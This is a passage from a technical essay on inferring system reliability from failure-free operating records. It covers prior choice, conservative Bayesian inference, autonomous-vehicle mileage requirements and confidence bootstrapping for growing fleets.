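The usual claim that the prior matters less as data accumulate rests on the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which requires, among other conditions, that the true value not lie at the edge of the possible range. A system that never fails has p = 0, which is at the edge. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) shows that the limiting posterior can then depend on how the prior behaves near the edge, through an exponent that equals *a* for a Beta prior. As the exponent approaches zero, so does the width of the posterior interval. *Penalising model component complexity* (2014) also notes that the choice of prior can remain important in large samples when the true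 value is at the boundary. If p is above zero, failures will eventually appear and the prior's influence will start to fade, but someone assessing a record without failures has not reached that point.

### Whether any prior is neutral

People who want a standard prior for problems without failures disagree about which to use. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior to its competitors. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, finds a rival "overall objective" prior inadequate when some outcomes have never occurred, and again recommends the uniform. By contrast, Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, class estimates from priors such as Jeffreys's as pessimistic. In the example here, the Jeffreys bound is about a third lower than the uniform one, so a regulator who wanted a pessimistic bound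 would do better with the uniform prior.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) identify a more basic difficulty with the common recipes for priors. Nearly all of them assume a particular model of the data, but a prior that expresses real knowledge of the system should not depend on how someone plans to measure it. The Jeffreys prior, for example, is supposed to represent ignorance, yet it changes with the test plan even when nobody has learned anything about the system. For a test with a fixed number of trials, it has a = b = 1/2. For a test that runs until the first failure, its density is proportional to 1/p near zero, like the log-uniform prior without a cut-off, and it gives no usable posterior if the system hasn't failed yet.

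A default prior is easier to defend as a convention. If a regulator fixes the same prior for every applicant, no company can improve its result by claiming greater confidence. The uniform prior also nearly reproduces the classical bound. This is a good reason to use a default prior for comparing test records, but it does not make 50% a good forecast of any particular system's chance of running as long again without a failure.

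Researchers can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only the likelihood. Browne and Eddings (2002), in *Letters to the Editor*, each suggested an alternative for people unwilling to state a prior. Browne offered a refined rule of three for small samples. Eddings proposed listing every value of p that makes the record at least, say, one eighth or one thirty-second as likely as the best-fitting value does. For 10,000 clean trials, these ranges end at 2.1 and 3.5 in 10,000, and a ratio of one twentieth gives the 95% confidence bound. Eddings agreed, however, that a decision needs a realistic prior. Winkler replied to both letters that decisions usually have to be made and that few readers could work out a posterior themselves. Researchers should therefore publish the likelihood but also commit to a prior, report the posterior, and check how the conclusions change under other reasonable priors.

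Eliciting a realistic prior is difficult, although Winkler and colleagues find it fairly easy to ask for an expected value and one or two percentiles and then fit a Beta distribution. Their prior for the contrast agent, fitted in this way, has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96, which puts half of the prior probability below a risk of roughly one in a billion. The judgements behind it were that the new agent was about as risky as the old one on average and probably not more than five times as risky. Neither implies an even chance that the agent is almost perfectly safe. That belief comes from the choice of a Beta distribution, and it is the main reason the posterior bound is so low.

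Zhao and colleagues object that an assessor who has to supply a complete prior will often pick a mathematically convenient distribution, and so add assumptions that no evidence supports. In their view, these assumptions may do no harm when the data dominate the result, but the conclusions can be very sensitive to them when there are few or no failures.

A prior that carries less weight can, counterintuitively, give a more optimistic result. Take two Beta priors that both have an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000, where the first carries the weight of 10,000 earlier trials and the second only 1,000. After 10,000 trials without failure, the first gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000 and a 67% chance of no failures in another 10,000 trials. The second gives 0.53 in 10,000 and 94%. To keep the same average with less weight, the second prior has to put more probability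 close to zero, where trials without failure do nothing to reduce it.

Defenders of informative priors can reply that better evidence would determine the prior's shape. Atwood and Vaurio recommend estimating the prior from failure data on similar equipment, which often gives more accurate results than a default. Like using a supplier's track record, this works to the extent that the new system is similar to the old ones. Gelman (2005) prefers to model events that come close to failure. None of 50 presidential elections ended in a tie, so the rule of succession would put the chance of one at 1/52. Gelman would instead estimate how often a state comes within 10,000 votes of a tie and calculate the chance of a tie from that. The same approach would suit near misses in environmental accidents. It brings in real data, but it moves part of the uncertainty into the model that links a near miss to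 the event.

Winkler's proposal to compare several priors is useful because it separates the claims that depend on the choice of prior from those that don't. All four priors in the table give at least 95% posterior confidence that p is below 3 in 10,000, but their predictions for the next 100,000 trials differ widely. Even the agreement on the bound covers only the priors that someone thought to try. For supplier B, whose systems are usually flawed, the same record gives only 58% confidence in that bound. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor searches every prior that fits the beliefs they can defend, instead of comparing a few convenient ones.

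## The view that the least favourable prior should decide: conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets an assessor use prior knowledge about a system without stating a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability p is below a target. Infinitely many priors are consistent with them. The assessor finds the one that, combined with the operating record, gives the result least favourable to the system, and reports that result. If it is good enough, the result from every other prior consistent with the stated beliefs is too.

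### Robust Bayesian statistics

The idea comes from robust Bayesian statistics, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In the 1980s, Berger argued that an answer is good only if every reasonable prior and every reasonable model of the data would give roughly the same answer. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, started from this position and asked how to check whether an answer meets that standard, since there are too many reasonable priors to try one by one.

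In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) studied a method in which the assessor states a complete prior but admits that some share of it may be wrong. The assessor then considers every distribution that could replace that share and works out how far the posterior result can move.

In the earlier example, half of supplier A's systems are sound, but only one in a hundred of supplier B's. Suppose that a tenth of the assessor's belief about each supplier could be misplaced. After 10,000 clean trials, the posterior confidence that p is below 4.6 in 10,000 is then between 99.0% and 99.4% for a system from A, and between 54% and 95% for one from B. The range for B is wide because the misplaced tenth might belong to systems that never fail, which would far outnumber the 1% that the assessor took to be sound.

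A robust analysis measures the gap between the best and worst results. As Salako and Muhammad explain in their 2025 paper, a conservative analysis checks only whether the worst one is acceptable. A regulator who wants 95% confidence in a system from B needs only the worst result, 54%, to see that the system falls short. In CBI, the assessor gives only the probability that p lies in one or more ranges and assumes nothing about the shape of the prior within them, whereas Berger and Berliner start from a complete prior.

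### The argument about a reactor

Bishop and colleagues introduced CBI in 2011 to examine a line of reasoning from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The software in the station's main protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because there was a simpler backup system whose reliability was easier to justify. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as the true value.

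Let ε be the stronger target, here 1 in 10,000, and θ the assessor's confidence that p is no higher than ε. With no test results, the prior with the highest expected failure probability puts θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ at p = 1, a system that always fails. The expected value is then

θε + (1 − θ).

Under the least favourable prior, an assessor who wants to claim a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 needs a confidence, θ, of at least 99.91% that the true probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. Any doubt about the stronger claim adds directly to the failure probability, so an assessor who is 99% confident of 1 in 10,000 can't claim better than about 1 in 100. Bishop and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is valid in principle but too conservative to be useful without test results.

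A single clean demand changes this, because a system that always fails would not have passed it. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that p is at most 5 in 10,000. The worst-case expected value of p is 105 in 10,000 before any testing, 30 in 10,000 after one clean demand, 5.7 after 50 and 5.04 after 1,000. After 50 clean demands, the least favourable prior places the remaining 1% of probability at a failure probability of about 1 in 50. A system that fails this often is bad enough to raise the expected value but still has a fair chance of passing 50 demands.

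The prior that looks worst before the test therefore need not be the worst after it. In a small example from Lavine, restated for a system under test, the system fails on 10% of trials with probability 0.8, on 80% with probability 0.1, and on 90% with probability 0.1. After one trial without failure, the chance of failure on the next is 12.9%. If the assessor moves the probability on the 80% failure rate to the 90% rate, that chance drops to 12.2%, because a system that fails nine times out of ten would probably have failed already.

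### Deriving the worst case for a confidence claim

Regulators more often ask for high confidence that p is below a bound b. The assessor again has prior confidence θ that p is at most ε, and b is larger than ε. After n clean trials, the posterior confidence in the claim is

G / (G + H),

where G is the sum of prior probability times likelihood, (1 − p)^n, over all values of p up to b, and H is the same sum over all values above b. The least favourable prior makes G small and H large.

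A probability of θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Everything there adds to G, and the likelihood falls as p rises, so G is smallest if all of θ sits at ε. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Between ε and b it would add to G, so the worst place for it is above b, and H is largest if it sits as close to b as possible, where the likelihood is highest. The worst-case posterior confidence is

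θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

No permitted prior gives exactly this value, because the second point has to lie just above b, but permitted priors can come arbitrarily close to it.

To find the number of clean trials needed for a confidence of c, it helps to write the result as odds:

c / (1 − c) = θ / (1 − θ) × [(1 − ε) / (1 − b)]^n.

For small failure rates the last factor is close to e^(n(b − ε)). Taking logarithms gives

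n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (b − ε).

The numerator is the difference, in log odds, between the confidence the assessor starts with and the confidence they want. Each clean trial reduces that difference by b − ε. This formula is the no-failure case of a more general theorem that Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

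### How many miles a vehicle needs

Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the theorem to the question that Kalra and Paddock had answered by counting alone. The bound b is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The developers aim for a vehicle a hundred times safer, so ε is 1.09 per 10 billion miles, and b − ε is 1.079 per 100 million miles.

With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the target, the logarithm is ln(0.95 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.9)), or 0.747. Dividing by b − ε gives 69 million miles, the distance the vehicle must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the logarithm is 5.14 and the distance is 476 million miles. Counting alone requires 275 million miles. The other entries in the table come from the same formula.

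| Prior confidence that the target is met | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 75% | 171 million | 324 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | none | 153 million |
| Counting alone | 275 million | 422 million |

Conservative Bayesian inference can thus require less driving than counting, even though it assumes the least favourable prior, because it uses prior knowledge that counting leaves out. If ε is far below b, the two methods require the same distance when θ = c/(1 + c), which is 0.487 for 95% confidence. In the vehicle example, they require the same distance when θ is 0.495. So an assessor who thinks it more likely than not that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs fewer miles than counting requires.

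The advantage also holds for less demanding targets. Zhao and colleagues consider industrial or agricultural vehicles on closed sites, with a target of 1 failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of 1 in 1,000. With 90% prior confidence, the formula requires about 830 miles without a failure, whereas counting requires 2,995, and both distances are easy to drive.

The row for 95% shows how much depends on θ. An assessor who is already 95% sure of the stronger claim needs no miles to be 95% sure of the weaker one. The logic is sound, but a company could exploit it by overstating its confidence, because CBI takes the worst case over the shape of the prior and accepts θ as given. If the assessor in the vehicle example claims 90% when the evidence supports only 50%, 69 million clean miles guarantee only 68% confidence, not 95%. Salako and Muhammad suggest replacing single probabilities with ranges in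 future work. For a record without failures, the worst-case confidence always rises with θ, so an assessor who can defend only a range should use its lower end.

The required distance also grows as b approaches ε. For a claim only 10% above the target, even an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion for counting alone. The least favourable prior then concentrates all belief on two nearly equal failure rates, so telling them apart takes a very long record.

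For a bound below ε, the worst-case confidence is zero however long the system has run without failure. The assessor has said only that p is probably at most ε, so a prior may still put all of the probability θ at ε itself, and under that prior p is certain to be above the bound. Bishop and colleagues found the same limit for the expected value and admitted that it is "too conservative". They thought most experts would accept any claim, however strong, if the system kept working for long enough.

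To get below ε, the assessor has to state a further belief, such as a small probability that p is below some much lower value. Bishop and colleagues doubt that people can do this well, because experts are poor at judging the extremes of a distribution. They think experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults, a possibility that matters most for forecasts of future operation.

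### Why each claim has its own worst case

A prior that is least favourable for one claim can be favourable for another. Suppose an assessor knows that half of supplier A's systems and 1% of supplier B's have a failure probability of at most 1 in 100,000, but knows nothing about the others. The table compares the worst cases after 10,000 failure-free trials with the earlier results, in which the assessor knew that all flawed systems have a failure probability of 5 in 10,000.

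| After 10,000 clean trials | A, complete prior | A, worst case | B, complete prior | B, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that p is below 4.6 in 10,000 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 57.6% | 47.8% |
| Expected value of p, per 100,000 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 22 | 27 |
| Chance of no failure in the next 10,000 trials | 90% | 75% | 52% | 16% |

Each row comes from a different prior. All the priors give the sound systems a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but they give the rest different rates. For supplier A, the worst failure rate for the other half is just above 4.6 in 10,000 when the claim is a bound, 1.4 in 10,000 when it is an expected value, and 1.0 in 10,000 when it is a forecast. All rates above the bound count equally against a confidence claim, so the worst is the one closest to the bound. For an expected value or a forecast, a somewhat lower rate gives a worse result because a system with that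 rate is more likely to have passed the test.

Knowing less also weakens some conclusions more than others. For supplier A, the confidence in the bound hardly changes, but the chance of another 10,000 trials without failure falls from 90% to 75%.

Zhao and colleagues warn against using one claim's worst-case prior to assess another claim. No permitted prior gives a worse result for a claim than that claim's own worst-case prior, so any error from substituting a different one will be optimistic. They illustrate this with their vehicle example, in which the assessor is 90% confident that the target is met, and their formulas show how large the error can be.

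The least favourable prior depends on the quantity being calculated. After one million miles without a death, the prior that gives the highest expected death rate puts the doubtful 10% at about one death per million miles. If an assessor used this prior to calculate the confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers, the result would be 96%, which appears to meet a 95% standard after one million miles instead of 69 million. The correct worst case is 90.1%, hardly more than before the test. The confidence of 96% is too high because the prior assigns the doubt to vehicles so dangerous that most of them would already have killed someone, so the clean record removes much of the doubt.

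The reverse mistake, using the worst prior for the confidence claim to find the worst expected death rate, is larger. That prior puts the doubtful 10% just above the human death rate, which gives an expected rate after one million miles of 1.2 deaths per billion miles, about a ninth of the human rate. The correct worst case is 39 per billion, more than three times the human rate. The two priors coincide only when the record is about 96 million miles long in this example, because the expected value is then worst when the doubtful 10% sits at the human rate.

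### Beliefs about several ranges

The first CBI papers each solved a particular problem with its own proof. In 2025, Salako and Muhammad gave a general solution for forecasts. The assessor divides the values from 0 to 1 into any number of ranges and states a probability for each. Among the priors that fit these probabilities, the solution finds the one that gives the lowest chance of m more trials without failure, after n without failure.

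The search looks impossible because a prior can take infinitely many shapes within each range, but only one point per range matters. Take any permitted prior and call its forecast φ. A value of p pulls the forecast down or up according to the size of

(1 − p)^n × [(1 − p)^m − φ].

The first factor is the chance that a system with that value would have passed the test, and the second compares its chance of surviving the next m trials with the forecast. Their product has a lowest point in each range, and moving all of the range's probability to that point can only lower the forecast. The worst-case prior therefore puts all of each range's probability on a single point.

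The product falls as p rises from zero, reaches its lowest value at a failure probability that can be called y, and then rises again. Setting its slope to zero gives

φ = (1 − y)^m × (n + m) / n.

The probability in each range lies as close to y as the range permits, which is why Salako and Muhammad describe y as an attractor. It lies at the upper end of a range entirely below y, at the lower end of a range entirely above y, and at y itself in the range that contains y.

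The forecast φ depends on y and y depends on φ, so the assessor guesses φ, calculates y from it, uses y to calculate a new φ, and repeats. For supplier A, with 10,000 past and 10,000 future trials, a first guess of φ = 100% gives a y of 0.7 in 10,000 and a forecast of 76.1%. The next round gives 75.0%, and further rounds barely change it. Salako and Muhammad report that the procedure converged quickly in every case they checked, but they have not proved that it does so for CBI problems in general.

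Salako and Muhammad examined how much weaker an assessor's conclusions become when the assessor specifies less of the prior. They started from the uniform prior in Littlewood and Wright's reactor example, under which 4,602 demands without failure support three different forecasts. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p: up to one in a million, from there to a second dividing point, and above that point. They tried three positions for the second dividing point.

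| Forecast | Demands needed, uniform prior | CBI, divided at 1 in 10,000 | CBI, divided at 1 in 50,000 | CBI, divided at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% chance that the next 46 are clean | 4,602 | 46,861 | 39,294 | 40,440 |
| 90% chance that the next 500 are clean | 4,602 | 49,322 | 41,140 | 42,247 |
| 82% chance that the next 1,000 are clean | 4,602 | 51,882 | 43,119 | 44,174 |

The conservative priors require 8.5 to 11 times as many clean demands as the uniform prior, although they assign the same probability to each range. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability on values of p above 1 in 10,000, but nearly all of that is on values high enough for a short test to rule out. Only 0.09% lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For the first forecast, the worst-case prior puts the whole 99.99% at about 2.4 in 10,000, and ruling out that value takes tens of thousands of clean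 demands.

These figures show how much the answer of 4,602 depended on the shape of the prior within the three ranges. They don't mean that real assessments need ten times as much testing, because few assessors hold the beliefs that the uniform prior implies. An assessor who could defend more of the prior's shape would need fewer demands. For example, stating the uniform prior's probability for every power of ten from one in a million upwards reduces the requirement for the first forecast from 46,861 to about 9,000. As the ranges become narrower, the result approaches the one that ordinary Bayesian inference gives with the complete prior.

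*Fixed-Point Characterisations of Extremal Distributions under Partial Distributional Constraints* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the solution to several unknown quantities and to ranges that overlap. An assessor can also specify averages, such as the expected value of p, and each one adds at most one point to the worst-case prior. The same mathematics gives worst cases for financial risk when an analyst knows how each investment behaves but not how they move together.

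### Whether the worst-case priors are too strange to use

No engineer believes that a vehicle's death rate must be either exactly one hundredth of the human rate or just above the human rate. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, observes that assigning probabilities to ranges is a natural way to express beliefs but allows "very wild priors". Someone who would reject a two-point prior from a colleague may wonder why it should decide whether a system is safe enough.

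For forecasts and expected values, the second point moves as the record grows. This is a further oddity, because nobody's belief before a test can depend on how long the test turned out to be. In the vehicle example, the worst prior for the expected death rate has its second point near one in a million after a million failure-free miles and near one in ten million after ten million. Classical sensitivity analysis permits this because it holds the data fixed while the prior varies. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2015) contrasts this approach with one in which the data vary too.

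Salako and Muhammad reply that these priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs *per se*". The assessor's beliefs are the stated probabilities, and the worst-case prior gives the most pessimistic conclusion that those beliefs and the record do not rule out. Pericchi similarly distinguishes between using a set of priors that must each be plausible and using a set that only has to be reasonable as a whole, "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors".

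If the assessor's real prior is a smooth curve that agrees with the stated probabilities, their posterior confidence after any record is at least as high as the reported figure, even though a different prior produces the lower limit each time. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the limit is useful. When the worst case falls short of what a regulator requires, the system may be inadequate, or the assessor may have said too little about their beliefs.

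Two-point priors are also more plausible for software than they look. A system with a single undetected fault has a failure probability close to the frequency of the circumstances that trigger the fault. If some of a supplier's systems have the fault and the rest don't, their failure probabilities will form two groups with nothing in between, like suppliers A and B. It is implausible, though, that the fault's frequency would always be the one that weakens the claim most.

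An assessor who can rule out such a coincidence needs much less testing. Suppose they can justify assuming that, above the target ε, higher death rates are never more probable than lower ones. The worst prior then spreads the doubtful 10% evenly from ε to about four times the human rate, instead of concentrating it just above the human rate. The distance required in the vehicle example falls from 69 million miles to about 17 million, so three quarters of the driving is needed only to exclude a peak of doubt just above the human rate. Berger and Berliner studied restrictions of this kind on the shape of the prior, and Pericchi notes that such restrictions make the calculations harder. This restriction is also difficult to justify for software that may contain one serious fault, because such a fault can produce the kind of peak that the restriction excludes.

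CBI's guarantee covers uncertainty about the prior, but it fails if the data or the model of the trials is misleading. Salako and Muhammad examined logs that show when the monitor inside an automated vehicle failed, but not whether it missed a hazard or raised a false alarm. They found that even an assessor who uses such logs conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

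## The view that only the near future should be claimed

Littlewood and Wright held that regulators need a forecast of operation without failure more than they need a bound on p. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini agree in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), but they make claims only about a limited period of future operation, such as a fleet's next year.

A claim about one year is easier to support than a claim about a tiny rate per mile, because a fleet drives a limited number of miles in a year. A fleet that will drive a million miles that year has a 99% chance of causing no deaths if its death rate is 1 per 100 million miles. If the rate is ten times as high, the chance is still 90%. The assessor can therefore conclude that the year will probably pass without a death even if they can't tell these two rates apart, which would take hundreds of millions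 of miles of driving.

### A chance of no faults at all

The method starts from P, the prior probability that the system is fault-free and p is exactly zero. A fault here means a design fault that could cause the defined kind of failure, so harmless bugs, worn brakes and other drivers' recklessness don't count.

A fault-free system never fails, so if a system has probability P of being fault-free, its chance of getting through a period of any length without a failure is at least P. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. An assessor who wants 90% confidence that it will survive them all could try to show that p, the probability of failure per demand, is at most 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by counting trials alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. A 90% probability that the system is fault-free gives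 the same assurance about its lifetime.

*Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions in the debate over critical software. One side demands statistics from realistic testing, and the other demands convincing signs that the software has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo use both kinds of evidence, because a high probability that software is fault-free is not enough to show that it is safe. Aircraft software with a 90% chance of being fault-free might, in the other 10% of cases, cause a catastrophe on one flight in a hundred. Few regulators would accept that, so the assessment also needs a record of operation to show that even a faulty system would rarely fail.

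### The worst case for the next stretch of operation

Suppose a system has completed n trials without a failure and will face r times as many in the future. If it is fault-free, it will pass them all. If it has a fault, the assessor assumes nothing about how often the fault causes a failure.

Let y be the chance that a faulty system would have passed the first n trials. If its failure probability is q, then y = (1 − q)^n, and its chance of passing the past and future trials together is y^(1+r). The chance of no future failure, given the clean record, is therefore

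[P + (1 − P)y^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)y].

As in other CBI forecasts, the least favourable prior puts all the doubt on a single value of q, so the worst case is the minimum of the expression over y between 0 and 1.

For P = 0.9 and r = 5, the expression has these values:

| Chance y that a faulty system passes the record | Chance of no failure over the next five times as long |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
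| 0.25 | 97.3% |
| 0.50 | 94.9% |
| 0.69 | 94.0% |
| 0.90 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 100% |

The worst faults are those with y between 0 and 1. At y = 0, a faulty system would already have failed, so the clean record proves there is no fault, and at y = 1, a faulty system practically never fails, so the fault does no harm. At y = 0.69, a faulty system fails about once every 2.7 record lengths. The clean record then raises the probability that the system has no fault only from 90% to 93%, and a faulty system has just a 16% chance of running for another five record lengths without failing.

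The result depends on the ratio r, not on the number of trials. With P = 0.9, 10,000 clean trials give at least a 94% chance of another 50,000, and a million give the same chance of another 5 million. For a further period only as long as the record, the worst case is 97%, or 83% if P is 0.5, so a clean record adds a good deal to a short forecast. For a period a hundred times as long as the record, the worst case with P = 0.9 is 90.5%, so the record adds almost nothing.

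The method works best when a system can be tested on more demands than it will face in its working life. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in its lifetime. After 1,000 test demands without a failure, its chance of surviving all 100 is at least 97%, even if P is only 0.5.

Strigini and Povyakalo warn against replacing the worst case with a uniform prior for the faulty systems. Nearly all of that prior's probability falls on systems that even a short test would expose, so it is less pessimistic than it looks. With P = 0.9 and 10,000 trials without failure, the uniform prior puts the chance of a failure in the next 50,000 trials at about 1 in 100,000, compared with 6 in 100 in the worst case.

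### The confidence horizon

An assessor can also fix the required confidence and ask how much future operation it covers. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the confidence horizon and write it as k times the past operation. At the minimum of the expression above, the slope is zero, which means that the required confidence c equals (k + 1)y^k. Solving for P gives

P / (1 − P) = c / (1 − c) × k / (k + 1) × [c / (k + 1)]^(1/k).

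For a future period five times as long as the past operation, P has to be about 0.92 for 95% confidence and 0.98 for 99% confidence. For a period a hundred times as long, 95% confidence requires a P of 0.95, so the assessor must already have almost all of that confidence before seeing the operating record.

The horizon grows with every clean trial, which suggests a policy for introducing a new system. The operator runs a small fleet, uses its clean record to justify a larger fleet, and repeats the process. Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping. An example in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* (Strigini, 2021) starts with one vehicle operating for one year. With k = 5, a clean year justifies five more vehicle-years, such as five vehicles for a year. If those are also clean, the total of six vehicle-years justifies another 30, and if those are clean,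 the new total of 36 would justify 180.

If P really is 0.92, accepting a 5% risk at every stage still leaves at least a 92% chance that the fleet never has an accident, however many stages there are. The risks don't keep adding up, because each stage without an accident makes it more likely that there is no fault to cause one later.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, think this reasoning explains how aircraft software certification works. The aircraft of one type may together make 100 million to a billion flights, whereas tests before certification might cover a thousand. The tests can't support a claim about the fleet's whole lifetime, but the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. Experience from those months then helps to justify the next six, with more aircraft.

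If P is 0.99, the test flights add little to the worst-case chance of flying another 10,000 times without a failure. A thousand clean flights raise it from 99%, which P alone already gave, to 99.3%.

### What happens when the fleet grows

The horizon is an amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose that vehicles enter service at a constant rate and all drive equally far. The number on the road then rises in proportion to the time t since production began, and the total distance driven rises in proportion to t². At the horizon, a further time h away, the total will be k + 1 times what it is now:

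(t + h)² = (k + 1)t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)t.

For k = 5, a year of operation without failures covers the next five years for a fixed fleet, but only about the next 17 months for a fleet that grows through constant production. The 17-month figure is the same whatever the rate of production.

The table shows the horizon at 95% confidence. It follows the table in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, except that the last row is recalculated from the formula for P.

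| Prior probability of fault-freeness | k, fixed fleet | √(k + 1) − 1, growing fleet | Horizon after 12 clean months, fixed fleet | Horizon after 12 clean months, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5 | 1.45 | 5 years | 17 months |
| 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 | 12 months | 5 months |
| 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 6 months | 2.7 months |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 17 days | 9 days |

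After a year of steady growth, an assessor who thinks there is an even chance of a fault can make claims about only the next month or so. At P = 0.1, the period that claims can cover is too short for most practical decisions.

If the fleet grows exponentially, the horizon stops lengthening, because the total distance always takes the same time to grow by a factor of k + 1. With k = 5, that time is about 2.6 times the fleet's doubling time, so a fleet that doubles every year has a horizon of about 31 months.

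A sudden expansion shortens the horizon at once. After five years of steady growth with k = 5, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the manufacturer then doubles production, it drops to 5.8 years. If production rises fourfold, it drops to 4.5 years and takes three more years without failures to return to 7.2. A manufacturer who plans the expansion should count the extra vehicles as soon as the horizon reaches the planned date, so the horizon starts to fall earlier but falls more gradually.

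The drop is larger when a small trial fleet goes straight into series production. Bishop and colleagues imagine five automated trucks, of a kind built for mines or factories, that run for two years without an accident. At k = 5, their record covers the same five trucks for another ten years. If ten new trucks then start work every month, it covers only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout. In both cases the horizon later lengthens, and the operator reaches 95% confidence in all remaining operation early in the fleet's life.

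### Whether a learned system can have a real chance of no faults

All of this depends on P, and an obvious objection is that nobody can honestly give a large neural network a 92% chance of having no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues largely agree, and consider it implausible that the control functions of most automated vehicles, which are complex and rely on machine learning, are free of faults.

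They make an exception for simple safety monitors. A monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle ahead has an easy task, and engineers may be able to verify it thoroughly in a mine or factory. On public roads, dangerous situations are too varied for that, and a car that brakes at every doubt would be useless. Strigini adds that a monitor's benefit depends on which hazards the main control system creates, so evidence about the monitor in one vehicle may not hold for another.

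For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues replace zero with a small bound ε. P then becomes the probability that p is at most ε, and the least favourable prior puts that probability at ε itself. The rest of the derivation stays the same, except that even a good system now has only a (1 − ε)^m chance of passing the next m trials. The worst case is exactly

(1 − ε)^m × the worst case with fault-freeness.

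The extra factor hardly matters over a short period. In one example, a developer has 80% confidence that a car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during road tests. These figures give k = 3. The developer runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month. Those 13 vehicle-months without an accident support the 90% claim for another 39, or about four more months for the nine cars. Over that distance the extra factor is 0.996.

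Over longer distances, the factor (1 − ε)^m becomes the main limit. It stays above 90% only if the future distance is below about 10.5 million kilometres, however long the clean record is. A thousand cars at the same monthly mileage would cover that distance in about a month. With fault-freeness, the horizon grows for as long as the record stays clean, but a non-zero bound caps it, so eventually a clean stage can no longer justify a larger one.

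CBI places this limit on any claim below ε, and Bishop and colleagues call the resulting forecast after a very long failure-free record "neither useful nor credible". A developer can raise the limit only with other evidence that lowers ε, such as further simulation or verification.

For a large fleet of cars, though, the limit is partly real. A fleet that averages one accident per 100 million kilometres has a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. A single accident also reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because it shows that the system is not fault-free and the assessor has assumed nothing about how high a faulty system's accident rate could be. Bishop and colleagues defend this for early operation, when an accident would be a strong warning. They accept that the method no longer works once even an acceptably safe fleet would start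 to have accidents.

### The first stage is still a gamble

The horizon is a multiple of past operation, so it is zero at the start. The decision to operate the first vehicle has to rest on the prior belief alone, and Bishop and colleagues themselves call that decision a "gamble". With P = 0.92, the risk of an accident in the first stage could be as high as 8%, more than the 5% that the policy allows later.

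A very strong safety claim does little to reduce this early risk because, as in the Sizewell B argument, any doubt about the claim adds directly to the worst-case failure probability. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers a claim of at most one failure in a billion flights. If the regulator is 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000 even if the claim is false, the upper limit on the risk of the next flight is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. The limit would be almost the same if the regulator were 99% confident in a rate of one in a trillion. Operation without failures lowers the limit slowly. If confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000 starts at 80%, the system has to complete about 1,000 trials without failure before the limit on its expected failure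 probability falls to 1 in 10,000.

Koopman argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes road users to undue risk. He sees the same problem in phased deployment and in arguments from "probably perfect" software. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he says that safety testing without a driver is itself unsafe. He would build confidence step by step in the safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe, rather than in the vehicle's mileage.

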